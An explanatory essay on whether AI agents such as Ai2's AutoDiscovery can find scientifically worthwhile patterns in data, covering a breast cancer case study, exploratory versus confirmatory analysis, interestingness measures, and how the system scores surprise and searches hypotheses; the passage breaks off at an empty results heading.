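# Can AI agents that analyse data on their own find patterns worth investigating in science?

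## Agents that explore data, and the argument for using them

AI agents for data exploration are programs that search a dataset for findings with little or no human direction. They are built on large language models, which learned to write text and program code from very large amounts of both. A language model becomes an *agent* when other software lets it plan, write and run code, read the output and decide what to do next. Research groups have been building such agents for scientific data since about 2024, and in February 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, opened one to any researcher with a data table to upload. It is still unclear how much of what these agents report is worth investigating.

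One of the best-documented trials of Ai2's AutoDiscovery system was in breast cancer. Oncologists in Seattle and Portland, working with Ai2 researchers, gave the system a table of 1,097 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive of tumour data. Each row was a patient and each column a *variable*, a measured quantity such as age, tumour type, stage, treatment, survival, mutations or the activity of a single gene.

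The system repeats the same cycle for every hypothesis, as Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) describe in *AutoDiscovery*. One copy of a language model writes a plan for an analysis in plain English, and a second predicts what the analysis will show; that prediction is the hypothesis. A third writes Python code, which an ordinary program executes. A fourth reads the printed results and, if the code crashed, returns it for repair, up to six attempts in all. A fifth checks that the analysis followed the plan and may order one revision. The planner then reads the results so far along that line of enquiry and plans the next analysis. AutoDiscovery prefers lines whose results contradict the model's prior expectations. In the cancer run, each hypothesis took about four minutes and cost about 19 cents.

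In the first run, the system had only a basic description of the table. It tested 100 hypotheses and rated 27 of them more likely to be true after the analysis than before. Majumder, Linak and colleagues, who report the work in *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, judged none of the 27 clinically useful. An oncologist then spent about four hours writing notes on these results, none longer than 47 words, and the team included the notes in a second run of 500 hypotheses. The third-ranked hypothesis in that run was that two genes, PDCD1 and CD274, are more active in invasive lobular breast tumours than in the more common ductal tumours. These genes encode the proteins that many immunotherapy drugs act on. Doctors had long regarded lobular cancer as a poor target for such drugs, and several trials had excluded these patients.

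A difference between groups like this one is a *pattern*, and so is a trend, an interaction between variables, an odd subgroup or a single outlying value. A *lead* is a pattern that an agent reports as worth following up.

The team followed this one up in METABRIC, a separate collection of European patients, which had 74 lobular and 696 ductal tumours of the largest subtype. Median PDCD1 activity was 5.54 in the lobular tumours and 5.48 in the ductal ones, with a p-value of 0.034. Median CD274 activity was 5.51 and 5.45 respectively, with a p-value of 0.032. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen if there were no real effect. If the two kinds of tumour did not differ in PDCD1, a gap this large would turn up in about one in 29 samples. Many fields customarily accept results with a p-value under 0.05. AutoDiscovery also used the records of 80 brain donors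 to test whether education alters the link between the spread of Alzheimer's damage and a person's last score on a mental test. The p-value was 0.976, so the data gave almost no sign of such an effect.

Finally, the team stained 12 lobular tumours and found more immune cells carrying the PD-1 protein (the product of PDCD1) than in healthy breast tissue. The comparison did not include ductal tumours, so the evidence for a difference between the two cancers still comes from the gene measurements, where the differences are small.

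### Exploring and confirming

The 500-hypothesis search and the check in METABRIC are different kinds of work. *Exploratory analysis* means looking through data to find hypotheses. *Confirmatory analysis* means testing a hypothesis that the researcher fixed in advance, on data that did not suggest it. The contrast comes from the American statistician John Tukey. According to *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026), he did not want anyone to take a promising exploratory result seriously as science until later studies had confirmed it. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) reports that most published definitions still agree that confirmatory work settles its hypotheses and analysis plan before the study starts, and that it often needs new data. New data matter because a pattern that stood out by luck in one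 set of rows will stand out again when someone tests it on the same rows.

Agents make this easy to miss because each cycle looks confirmatory, with the system stating a hypothesis before testing it. But after the first cycle, every hypothesis draws on earlier results from the same table, so the whole run, including its p-values, is exploratory.

The statistician Andrew Gelman disputes the division between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. In *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing* (2025), he argues that p-values and graphs are both ways of checking a model, and that people are wrong to set them against each other. He objects to classifying techniques as one or the other, which doesn't affect the separate point, more relevant to agents, about which data can count as a test.

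Tukey (1980), in *We need both exploratory and confirmatory*, argued that finding the question is often more important than finding the answer, and that confirmatory analysis is easier to teach and to computerize than exploratory analysis. Agents that explore data attempt the part he considered harder. Their hypotheses can fairly earn acceptance under the rule in *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), which allows a hypothesis to come from any source, such as an expert's hunch or a language model, as long as the procedure that produced it never used the data that test it.

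### How much supervision

Researchers also sort this work by who asks the question. In *goal-driven* work, a person does. *DiscoveryBench* (2024), a set of test problems taken largely from published papers, gives the agent a dataset and a goal and asks for a hypothesis that answers the goal. The hypothesis must state a context, some variables and a relationship between them. In the cancer example, the context is breast tumours after adjustment for hormone-receptor and HER2 status, the variables are tumour type and the activity of the two genes, and the relationship is that activity is higher in lobular tumours. In *open-ended* work, the agent gets only the dataset and has to find its own questions. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) uses "open-ended" for something in between, where the agent gets a dataset and an outcome, such as whether a customer buys, and must work out which variables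 drive that outcome, under what conditions, and through how many separate mechanisms.

Some evidence suggests that open-ended analysis matters for discovery in people too. *Goals, Process, and Challenges of Exploratory Data Analysis* (2019) reports interviews with working analysts. All of them examined the shape and quality of their data, but they reliably made discoveries only when the analysis was open-ended.

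"Without supervision" is therefore a matter of degree. In the cancer study, people chose the data and the agent chose the questions, though in the second run it had an oncologist's notes. People also decided when the agent would stop, by setting a budget of hypotheses for AutoDiscovery to work through, and which results to report. They selected the 13 hypotheses with the largest upward shift in belief, set aside the top two as not actionable, and took the next one to the laboratory. Even the unguided run began with a human description of the table. The setup screen in Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) has a field for this description, "to seed the system's beliefs", and an optional field for lessons from earlier runs.

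Ai2's September 2026 newsletter describes the lobular finding without mentioning the notes, but Majumder and colleagues credit the notes with a marked improvement. It is hard to be sure the notes caused it, since the run with notes was also five times as long and the team did not try 500 hypotheses without them. In their 2026 survey, *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues rate autonomy separately for each stage of research, and expect people to keep the framing of problems and the critical judgement. On present evidence, that describes the agents' work better than saying they do it "on their own".

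### The argument in four premises

Attempts to automate discovery go back about fifty years. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician generated and modified small programs in search of interesting mathematical concepts. Around 1980 Pat Langley's BACON programs recovered known physical laws, such as Kepler's third, from tables of numbers. AutoClass (1986) sorted cases into classes by Bayesian statistics. In *Data-driven Discovery with Large Generative Models*, Majumder, Surana and colleagues (2024) attribute the limits of Langley's programs to a severe lack of computing power. Data mining, which grew up in the 1990s, uses programs that count through enormous numbers of combinations and keep whatever passes a statistical threshold. Such programs are still much faster than agents. Agarwal and colleagues wrote one for comparison that could run ready-made tests on up to a million subsets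 of a table in under ten minutes, while their agent needed an average of 75 seconds for a single hypothesis. But the program could not interpret what the columns meant, and its findings were mostly shallow. Agents that use language models can interpret column names. In a national survey with columns labelled DISSAVED and SAMESAVE, for example, Majumder and colleagues' agent recognised that both bear on "time preference", how strongly people favour the present over the future, and built its analysis of body weight around them.

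Ai2's researchers make the case for such agents most often, usually in pieces. Laid out in order, it has four premises:

1. Datasets hold real patterns that nobody has looked for, because attention is scarce and data is not.
2. Agents can detect such patterns.
3. Agents can tell which of them are worth investigating.
4. Their leads are true often enough to repay the follow-up.

Ai2 states the opening premise directly: "Every dataset holds findings no one has looked for yet." Bodhisattwa Majumder, who led the work at Ai2, said in The AI Economy's *Ai2’s AutoDiscovery Uses AI to Find Hidden Hypotheses in Big Data* that researchers have a few surface-level ideas about a dataset and then get stuck in an "ideation bottleneck". He is modest about the fourth premise. He estimates that people find 60 to 70 percent of the system's hypotheses surprising, and that "one or two" of those might be worth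 a paper.

A low hit rate can still be worthwhile, depending on how much money and time it takes to produce and check each lead and how valuable a true one is. The two cancer runs together cost roughly $120 in computing and took about four hours of a specialist's time, so a single sound lead in 600 hypotheses could justify them both. If checking each lead took a year of laboratory work, the same hit rate would be far too low.

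### Is attention really what is scarce?

Part of the first premise follows from arithmetic. A table with 60 variables contains 1,770 pairs of variables and 34,220 triples, and any of these may behave differently in some subgroup of the rows. Nobody checks them all, and a table of gene activity has thousands of variables, so unexamined combinations certainly exist. It is less certain whether they contain anything real that someone would want to know, and whether people skipped them for lack of time or lack of interest.

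In some cases it does look like lack of time. Majumder described an oceanographer who has spent 27 years diving on reefs in the Gulf of California, whose days go on collecting and digitising samples, and who has no obvious place to start on the analysis. Ai2's *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery* (2026) describes an experiment by Sanchaita Hazra, an economist at the University of Utah, on how academic authors edit abstracts written by AI or by people. AutoDiscovery reported that authors with doctorates edited the AI-written abstracts substantially more than authors with lesser degrees. Hazra had not set out to study this, but then confirmed the effect independently. The example is nice but small, and Hazra is not a disinterested witness, having co-authored the 2024 paper that called for systems of this kind. *DiscoveryBench* offers more impartial support. It reports that reconstructing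 the analyses behind published papers could lead to further hypotheses that the data supported and the papers had never reported.

Academic incentives probably also leave data underexplored. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* notes that exploratory analysis has not been a path to publication or prestige. Researchers' attention is also uneven as well as scarce. In a review that Majumder and colleagues cite, 39 of 93 late-stage breast-cancer trials excluded lobular cancer and only three analysed it separately.

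Majumder and colleagues' own finding is an awkward example of a pattern nobody had looked for, because earlier studies had examined the question and disagreed. *Invasive lobular and ductal breast carcinoma differ in immune response* (2018) compares the same two tumour types in the same two datasets, The Cancer Genome Atlas and METABRIC, and reports a stronger response in lobular tumours. *Immune infiltration in invasive lobular breast cancer* (Desmedt, Salgado and colleagues, 2018) reports what seems to be the opposite, with about a fifth fewer immune cells infiltrating lobular tumours than ductal ones. Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that earlier directed studies had suggested a stronger immune response, and claim as their own addition that it holds across subtypes, that an unbiased search found it, and that they checked it in tissue. The agent brought an unsettled question back to the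 attention of someone able to pursue it, which is useful but falls short of finding a pattern nobody had looked for.

A more basic objection is that in many fields progress was never limited by a shortage of hypotheses. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes this objection, noting that synthesising a compound takes days to weeks, toxicity testing takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years, and that most hypotheses fail along the way however clever their source. If testing is the constraint, an agent that produces hundreds of leads only adds to the backlog of untested ones. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) raises the same worry about experimental designs, which could multiply far faster than researchers can carry them out.

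*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where experiments set the pace, AI can re-examine earlier results at a scale no individual could match, and so improve the next experiment. This seems right, but how far it holds depends on whether a second, independent dataset already exists. The cancer team could test its lead in METABRIC without recruiting any patients. A field with only one archive has to collect new data before it can confirm anything, so experiments again set the pace. The cancer team faces the same delay at the next step, because only a trial can show whether lobular patients benefit from immunotherapy.

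Agents also cannot reach all data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that much of it sits in paper notebooks, obsolete file formats and company databases. Hospital records are another example. Ai2's public service does not accept confidential data, so the Seattle cancer centre is now installing AutoDiscovery on its own servers, according to Ai2's announcement of August 2026.

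The premise is too broad if applied to every dataset. It is most plausible where archives are rich and machine-readable and include more than one independent dataset, as in cancer genomics. It is least plausible where new measurements are expensive and few already exist.

Even there, attention is still scarce when an agent explores the data, because someone has to read what it finds. The oncologist needed about ten minutes for each hypothesis. By the end of May 2026, AutoDiscovery's users had generated more than 46,000 of them. At that pace, reading them all would take an expert over 7,600 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work.

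## What makes a pattern worth investigating

Nobody is going to check 46,000 hypotheses, so someone has to choose among them. A lead is worth following up when

*probability that it is real × value if it is real > cost of checking.*

The value of a finding and the time needed to check it have to be measured in the same units. A laboratory could use days of work, with the value being the number of days it would gladly give to have the finding established. Suppose a lead has a 0.1 probability of being right, would be worth 100 days, and would take 5 days to check. The expected return is 10 days, twice the time the check takes, so the laboratory should check it even though nine in ten such leads will come to nothing. If a lead has a 0.95 probability of being right but would be worth only 2 days, the expected return is 1.9 days, and the laboratory should not spend 5 days checking it. Even if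 the lead were certain to be right, it would return only 2 days.

In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce complained that hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood" while testing each one takes time, energy and money. He advised trying a hypothesis that takes two or three days to test before one that takes a month, even if the quicker one looks a good deal less likely. The quicker test can return more per day. If either hypothesis would be worth 100 if confirmed, a three-day test with a 0.1 chance of success returns about 3.3 per day on average, and a thirty-day test with a 0.5 chance returns about 1.7.

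Peirce also distrusted the probabilities, which he thought were mostly subjective. He would base a decision on them only in extreme cases, such as a man's claim that he can turn lead into gold. His warning is fair because the first number in the rule is usually a guess, but a rough guess is often enough. In the first example above, any probability over 0.05 leads to the same decision.

Philosophers now call this "pursuitworthiness". Fischer (2026), in *Pursuitworthy Experiments*, traces the term to Larry Laudan's 1977 distinction between accepting a theory as true and pursuing it, which means working on it. A scientist can reasonably pursue a lead without having good reason to accept it. Fischer weighs expected gains in knowledge against costs, much as the rule above does, and concedes that gains are hard to compare when the questions are very different. This is less of a problem for leads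 from a single dataset, which mostly concern the same subject.

In practice, researchers also check patterns in stages, and each stage is a separate decision. The cancer team stained tumours only after its lead had held up in METABRIC, so the first check only had to be worth the small effort it took.

### Six properties that are easy to mistake for worth

A result is *statistically significant* when its p-value falls below the field's chosen threshold. The p-value depends on sample size as well as the size of the difference. Suppose average blood pressure differs by 0.1 units between two groups of 500,000 patients, and individual readings have a standard deviation of 20 units. The p-value is about 0.01, but the difference is too small to affect treatment. A pattern with a p-value of 0.15 in a small dataset can still be worth checking if the check is easy and the finding would matter.

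Filtering by *effect size*, the magnitude of a difference or relationship, would remove the blood-pressure result. But the largest effects are often the most obvious. *Are We Really Discovering "Interesting" Knowledge From Data?* (Freitas, 2006) describes a search of census data that produced the rules that five-year-olds don't work and men don't give birth. In another project, a program found 29,050 rules, of which the user considered 220 interesting or unexpected. Small effects can also matter a great deal. A treatment that lowers the risk of death by one percentage point saves 10,000 lives in every million patients.

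An *anomaly* is a value or group that lies far from the rest. A patient aged 999 is an anomaly, but the age is almost certainly a code for a missing value. The small difference in PDCD1 activity between lobular and ductal tumours is a lead worth checking, even if no single tumour looked odd.

People often use *novelty* and *surprise* interchangeably, but notes from the University of Regina on a survey by Liqiang Geng and H. J. Hamilton distinguish them. A pattern is novel to a person who did not know it and could not have inferred it. It is surprising if it contradicts what the person believed. The average length of lobular cancer patients' surnames would be novel to everyone but not worth investigating. The immune response in lobular tumours was worth studying even though it was an old question.

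Surprising patterns are not always useful, and useful ones are not always surprising. *On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery* (Silberschatz and Tuzhilin, 1995) gives an example of each. In the first, only 8 percent of students in a university course returned their evaluation forms, when 60 to 90 percent is normal. The head of department is surprised but, they argue, can do nothing about it. In the second, a professor's ratings are as good as ever, which lets the head nominate him for a teaching award. That pattern is useful, but there is nothing in it to investigate. Much of astronomy, by contrast, offers a great deal to investigate but has no foreseeable use.

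### Five hard cases

In the mid-1990s, American researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. One of their programs learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the care was so good that their death rate fell below that of other patients. Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted a newer kind of model to 14,199 of the patients.

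How likely this pattern is to be real depends on the claim drawn from it. The claim that patients with asthma died less often is almost certainly true. The claim that asthma protects against pneumonia is false, and a hospital that acted on it would send some of its most vulnerable patients home. A third claim, that early intensive care saves lives in pneumonia, is plausible and valuable. An analyst needs background knowledge to choose among these claims, because none of the table's 46 variables recorded admission to intensive care.

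The value of the pattern also depends on who uses it. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to predict patients' outcomes under the care they actually get. Doctors deciding on that care need a repaired version.

An instrument's faults are harder to recognise for anyone who did not build it. The radio telescope that Jocelyn Bell Burnell operated as a doctoral student at Cambridge in 1967 lost much of its sensitivity in cold weather. An agent given its recordings and a temperature log would probably find that radio sources appear fainter on cold nights. This pattern would be strong, repeatable and surprising, but it would be an *artefact*, a pattern that comes from the measurement or processing rather than from the thing studied. It would almost certainly not lead to a discovery in astronomy,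 yet it is well worth checking as a sign of a fault, because the check is easy and the fault affects everything else in the data.

The pneumonia table also contains an artefact. It lists a heart rate of zero for 91 percent of patients and a rate between 40 and 120 for none. Caruana and colleagues worked out that zero meant normal or unmeasured. Someone who took the zeros literally would wrongly report that thousands of patients had no pulse and that most of them recovered.

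Silberschatz and Tuzhilin call a belief "hard" if no evidence may change it, such as the belief that a class cannot return more forms than it has students. When data contradict a hard belief, the data are wrong. Deciding which beliefs to treat as hard requires knowing how people collected and coded the data.

Agarwal and colleagues found that AutoDiscovery's surprises were more often expected effects that failed to appear than unlikely effects that did. A missing effect can be a very valuable finding if doctors or policymakers rely on that effect, but it can also mean that the analysis was wrong or the sample too small. AutoDiscovery's test of education and Alzheimer's damage had only 80 brain donors. In a sample of that size, a real correlation of 0.2 would fail to reach significance at the 0.05 level more than half the time. That test looked for an effect in which one variable alters the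 link between two others, which usually takes even more data to detect. Before treating a missing effect as important, an analyst has to ask how large an effect the data could have revealed and whether anyone was relying on it.

A pattern in a very small group can easily arise by chance. Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026), in *SLEUTHBENCH*, a set of tests for agents, add a very rare group to a table and ask whether there is enough evidence to make claims about it. Suppose that 30 percent of patients respond to a drug, and that all three patients with some rare mutation responded. Three patients picked at random would all respond 2.7 percent of the time, so a table with dozens of such groups will quite likely contain one by luck. The lead is probably false, but whether to check it also depends on how much work the check takes. If the hospital can look up ten more patients with the mutation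 in an afternoon, the lead is worth checking, but if the only possible check is a new trial, it can wait for more cases.

The last case is a success. Bell Burnell's telescope was built to find quasars, which are very distant, compact sources of radio waves. It produced 96 feet of paper chart a day, which she read by eye. In *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*, Bell Burnell (1979) recalls noticing "a bit of 'scruff'" that did not look like a quasar or man-made interference, and remembering that she had seen it before from the same patch of sky. According to slides from a later talk by Bell Burnell, the scruff took up about half a centimetre in every 120 metres of chart, or one part in 24,000.

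She and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, decided to record the source at higher speed. For weeks she got nothing but noise. At the end of November the chart showed pulses one and a third seconds apart, and Hewish's first reaction was that people must be making them. The two of them then worked through the explanations:

- The signal kept time with the stars, which return to the same place about four minutes earlier each day. That ruled out most sources on Earth.
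- They considered and eliminated radar reflected off the Moon, satellites in peculiar orbits, and a large corrugated metal building near the telescope.
- Colleagues picked up the pulses with a different telescope and receiver, so the equipment was not at fault.
- Another colleague measured how the signal had spread out on its way through space, and placed the source outside the solar system but inside the galaxy.
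- If the pulses had come from a civilisation on an orbiting planet, their timing would have shifted with the orbit. The only shift came from the Earth's own motion.

Just before Christmas, Bell Burnell found a second source, pulsing every 1.2 seconds, in a different part of the sky. These were the first pulsars discovered, which astronomers now understand to be rapidly spinning neutron stars.

At the start, the scruff was unlikely to be anything new, but it would be enormously valuable if it was. The first checks took only her time, though her routine chart reading fell behind. Each check raised or lowered the odds that the scruff was new before she made the next one. She could recognise the scruff because she had read hundreds of feet of the telescope's output and knew what it ordinarily looked like.

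Background knowledge had both benefits and risks in the discovery of pulsars. Hewish knew that a pulse every one and a third seconds was too fast for anything as large as a star. Bell Burnell credits her "truly remarkable depth of ignorance" for not seeing why the pulses couldn't come from a star. If they had treated this limit as certain, they would have thrown the signal away as bad data. The signal was also irrelevant to the task she had been set, and she put the pulsars in an appendix to her thesis. Seeing their value took a sense of what astronomers outside the project would care about.

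### The first attempts at a formula

Data mining researchers faced the problem of too many patterns in the 1990s and tried to solve it by scoring each pattern for "interestingness". Some of these measures are *objective*, meaning they use only the pattern and the data. Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro proposed one of the simplest in 1991. It takes the number of records in which two things occur together and subtracts the number expected if they were unrelated. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, 200 take a drug, 300 have a rash, and 90 have both. If the drug and the rash were unrelated, about 60 patients would be expected to have both, so the score is 30.

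Suppose that 500 of the patients are women and 60 are pregnant. All 60 pregnant patients are women, chance would give 30, and the score is again 30. The formula gives the same score to a possible side effect and to the fact that pregnant patients are women, because it takes no account of what the columns mean or what the reader already knows.

*Subjective* measures try to account for what the reader already believes. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin started from a list of the user's beliefs, each with a probability. A pattern's score is the change it causes in each probability, divided by the original probability and added up over all the beliefs. In their example, the user is 85 percent sure that students rate instructors above courses. A new report that supports this belief raises the probability to 89 percent, a relative change of about 5 percent. A report that contradicts it lowers the probability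 to 79 percent, a relative change of about 7 percent, so the contradicting report scores higher. Bayesian surprise, which guides AutoDiscovery, is closely related.

KEFIR, a program for analysing health-insurance claims, came closest to the decision rule. It estimated a finding's worth from the money at stake and the chance that a recommended action would succeed. In one of its reports, reproduced in KDnuggets' *Overview Report*, the average hospital stay was 6.2 days against an expected 4.8, and KEFIR valued the excess at about $934,000. This approach worked because insurers measure value in dollars and experts had already listed the possible types of finding and an action for each. Exploratory science has neither a single measure of value nor such a list.

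Objective measures were easier to build, and for years their inventors assumed that the scores matched what users found interesting. Freitas reviews experiments that tested this assumption. One compared 39 measures with a user's own ratings of rules from a hepatitis dataset, and the best correlation was 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. Another tested 11 measures on eight datasets, with one user per dataset. Of the 88 correlations, 31 reached 0.6, but no measure did well on all the datasets. A larger study with 45 users found weaker correlations overall.

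Subjective measures have been hard to use in practice because somebody has to write down what the user believes. According to the Regina notes, no known data-mining system represents everything a user knows. In 2006 Freitas suggested extracting that background knowledge automatically from the published literature. Language models are trained on much of that literature and now supply a rough version of this knowledge, which is the best reason to expect agents to do better than the older programs.

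### Whose interest counts

Even a perfect record of what one scientist finds interesting would poorly predict what another finds interesting. In the largest experiment on this, which used finished papers, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same 882 submissions in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23 percent of them. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35 percent. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

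The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 papers for special prominence and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This suggests that it would be hard to pick out the best five leads from a run of 500. Even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when they ranked papers they had written together.

A lead contains much less information than a finished paper, and judgements of early ideas are noisy too. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) examines expert scores for the novelty of 98 research ideas on a ten-point scale. Pairs of experts gave the same score 19.6 percent of the time and came within one point 49.1 percent of the time, while random scoring would give 10 and 28 percent. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), people chose the better idea in each of 100 pairs of computer-science ideas. Their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance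 and 1 is perfect. Language models doing a similar task reached 0.97, but agreement among models is not evidence that they are right.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two experienced researchers compared machine-written proposals with reference proposals and agreed on likely impact in 12 of 15 cases and on originality in 13. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement on impact could be anywhere from about 52 to 96 percent, so this result doesn't outweigh the larger studies.

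Being interesting is also different from being worth investigating. *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) asked 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate how interesting they found more than 4,400 ideas that a language model had tailored to their work. The average rating was 2.40 out of 5 and the most common was 1, though about a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or 5. Gu and Krenn treat interest as an early signal that an idea deserves more thought, but note that an important idea can be obvious and an interesting one can be impractical at present. The group leaders found ideas built around pairs of concepts that a model expected to attract many citations, if anything, slightly less interesting than ideas built around random pairs.

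Some of this disagreement is noise, but some of it is legitimate. A lead about lobular tumours is more valuable to an oncologist who treats them than to one who doesn't, and the two should rate it differently. Agarwal and colleagues cite the disagreement among scientists as a reason not to let an agent search for whatever seems interesting. They had AutoDiscovery search for surprise because they could define it precisely. Their human judges did not fully agree about surprise either. Agreement scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.71 and were highest among the judges who knew the subject best.

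## Surprise as a measure an agent can compute

A program can compute surprise by asking a language model the same question many times, before and after showing it a result, and measuring how much its answers change. In 2005 Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi defined *Bayesian surprise* as the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing some data. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model as the observer.

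They also had some reason to expect surprise to be a useful guide. In *AutoDS*, the post that launched the system under its earlier name, Majumder and Agarwal (2025) cite a 2023 study by Feng Shi and James Evans as evidence that improbable hypotheses often have more scientific impact. Shi and Evans studied unusual combinations of research topics and contexts, but only in published work, which authors and reviewers had already checked for errors. Nobody has checked an agent's raw output, and a result that contradicts well-founded expectations is more often false than one that agrees with them.

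### From answers to a score

In AutoDiscovery, a model's "belief" in a hypothesis means only how often it answers "true" when asked whether the hypothesis is true. For example, before any analysis of whether PDCD1 is more active in lobular tumours than in ductal ones, AutoDiscovery asks the model *n* times whether this hypothesis is true and counts the "true" answers. The answers can differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. After the agent runs its analysis, AutoDiscovery asks the question *n* more times with the result in the prompt. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o with *n* set to 30, so each hypothesis took 60 questions.

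Eight "true" answers out of ten could come from a model that leans 70 percent towards "true" or from one that leans 90 percent. To allow for this, the method describes belief with a *Beta distribution*, which spreads probability over all the values from 0 to 1. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, fix its shape. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it gets narrower as the two numbers grow. The starting point is Beta(1, 1), which makes every value equally likely. Each "true" answer adds one to *a* and each "false" answer adds one to *b*. If the model answers "true" *k* times before the test, its prior belief is

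Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*).

If it answers "true" *m* times after the test, its posterior belief is

Beta(1 + *k* + *m*, 1 + (*n* − *k*) + (*n* − *m*)).

The posterior includes the earlier answers because language models' answers tend not to reflect their priors once they are shown new evidence. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan, and its mean belief was 0.96. They then showed it 25 statements in favour and 25 against. Its new answers averaged 0.51, as if it had started with no prior belief. Combining the two sets of answers gave 0.74, which is closer to how people revise a strong belief when the evidence is evenly split.

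The distance between the two distributions is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability density to the old one, averaged over all possible values with the new density as the weight. It is zero if the belief has not changed and grows as the new belief gives more probability to values that the old one made unlikely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

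Agarwal and colleagues also require the mean belief to cross 0.5, from leaning "true" to leaning "false" or the reverse, so that not every small change counts as a surprise. A mean that starts or ends at exactly 0.5 qualifies too, if it moves. The table shows how this works for three hypotheses with *n* = 10.

| "True" answers before | "True" answers after | Prior | Posterior | Mean before | Mean after | Divergence (nats) | Counts as a surprise? |
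|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | Beta(9, 3) | Beta(10, 12) | 0.75 | 0.45 | 2.4 | Yes |
| 10 | 1 | Beta(11, 1) | Beta(12, 10) | 0.92 | 0.55 | 4.7 | No |
| 5 | 6 | Beta(6, 6) | Beta(12, 10) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.13 | Yes |

In the second row, the model goes from unanimous agreement to near-unanimous disagreement. The divergence is almost twice that of the first row, but the mean falls only to 12/22 (0.545), so the reversal doesn't count. In the third row, one extra "true" answer does count.

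If the model leans "true" before the test, a result counts as a surprise only if the model answers "false" at least as many times afterwards as it answered "true" before. A firmer initial belief therefore makes a surprise harder to register. For example, a model that answered "true" 30 times out of 30 before the test must answer "false" all 30 times afterwards.

The 2025 rule has some merit, because when a well-supported belief and a single automated analysis disagree, the analysis is often at fault. But overturning the firmest beliefs would matter most, and the rule could hide those cases. The rule also made the divergence irrelevant to AutoDiscovery's search. The reward was 1 for a surprise and 0 otherwise, and the divergence is above zero whenever the mean has moved, so only the two means affected the reward.

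In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the divergence with the change in the mean and made the reward grow with the size of that change. The change is 0.30 in the first row and 0.37 in the second, so reversing the firmer belief now scores higher. They also let researchers set an *evidence weight*. With a weight of 2, each answer after the test counts twice, and the second row would end at Beta(13, 19), with a mean of 0.41.

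A model that leans 75 percent towards a hypothesis will tend to answer "true" more than 75 percent of the time if its only other choice is "false". Repeatedly asking the yes-or-no question therefore made a moderate opinion look firm, and under the 2025 rule this also made the opinion harder to overturn. The revised version offers five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

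A sixth option, "cannot comment", distinguishes balanced evidence from no evidence. In an example from Ai2, AutoDiscovery analysed a breast cancer dataset and found that patients with mutations in the gene PIK3CA had fewer mutations in TP53 than chance would predict. The model's mean belief in this pattern rose from 0.50 to 0.82. The initial 0.50 could mean that the model's training data included arguments on both sides, or that it included nothing on the subject. Only in the first case did the new data settle a question already covered in training.

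### Searching for more surprises

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. Each new hypothesis branches off an earlier one. To decide which branch to extend, the program uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Selection: the program starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing the branch with the highest score at each fork.
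2. Expansion: the model proposes a new hypothesis at the chosen point.
3. Execution: the agent tests the hypothesis and works out the reward.
4. Backpropagation: the program adds the reward, and one visit, to the record of every hypothesis on the path back to the root.

The score of a branch is

(surprises in the branch ÷ visits to the branch) + *C* × √(2 ln(visits to its parent) ÷ visits to the branch).

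The first part favours branches that have produced surprises. The second part favours branches that the program has rarely visited, and the constant *C* sets the weight of this second part. Suppose a parent has 25 visits and two branches. One branch has produced 8 surprises in 20 visits and the other 1 surprise in 5. With *C* = 1, the scores are 0.97 and 1.33, so the program picks the second branch even though its success rate is half as high. With *C* = 0, it would choose the first.

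A language model can nearly always add another hypothesis to any branch, so the tree could keep widening forever. The 2025 version capped the number of branches at each point and raised the cap slowly as visits accumulated, a technique called *progressive widening*. The trees still came out wide and shallow, which meant simpler hypotheses. The revised version compares each hypothesis with its own branches and stops wherever the score is highest, which produces longer chains and more complex hypotheses.

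### What the experiments found

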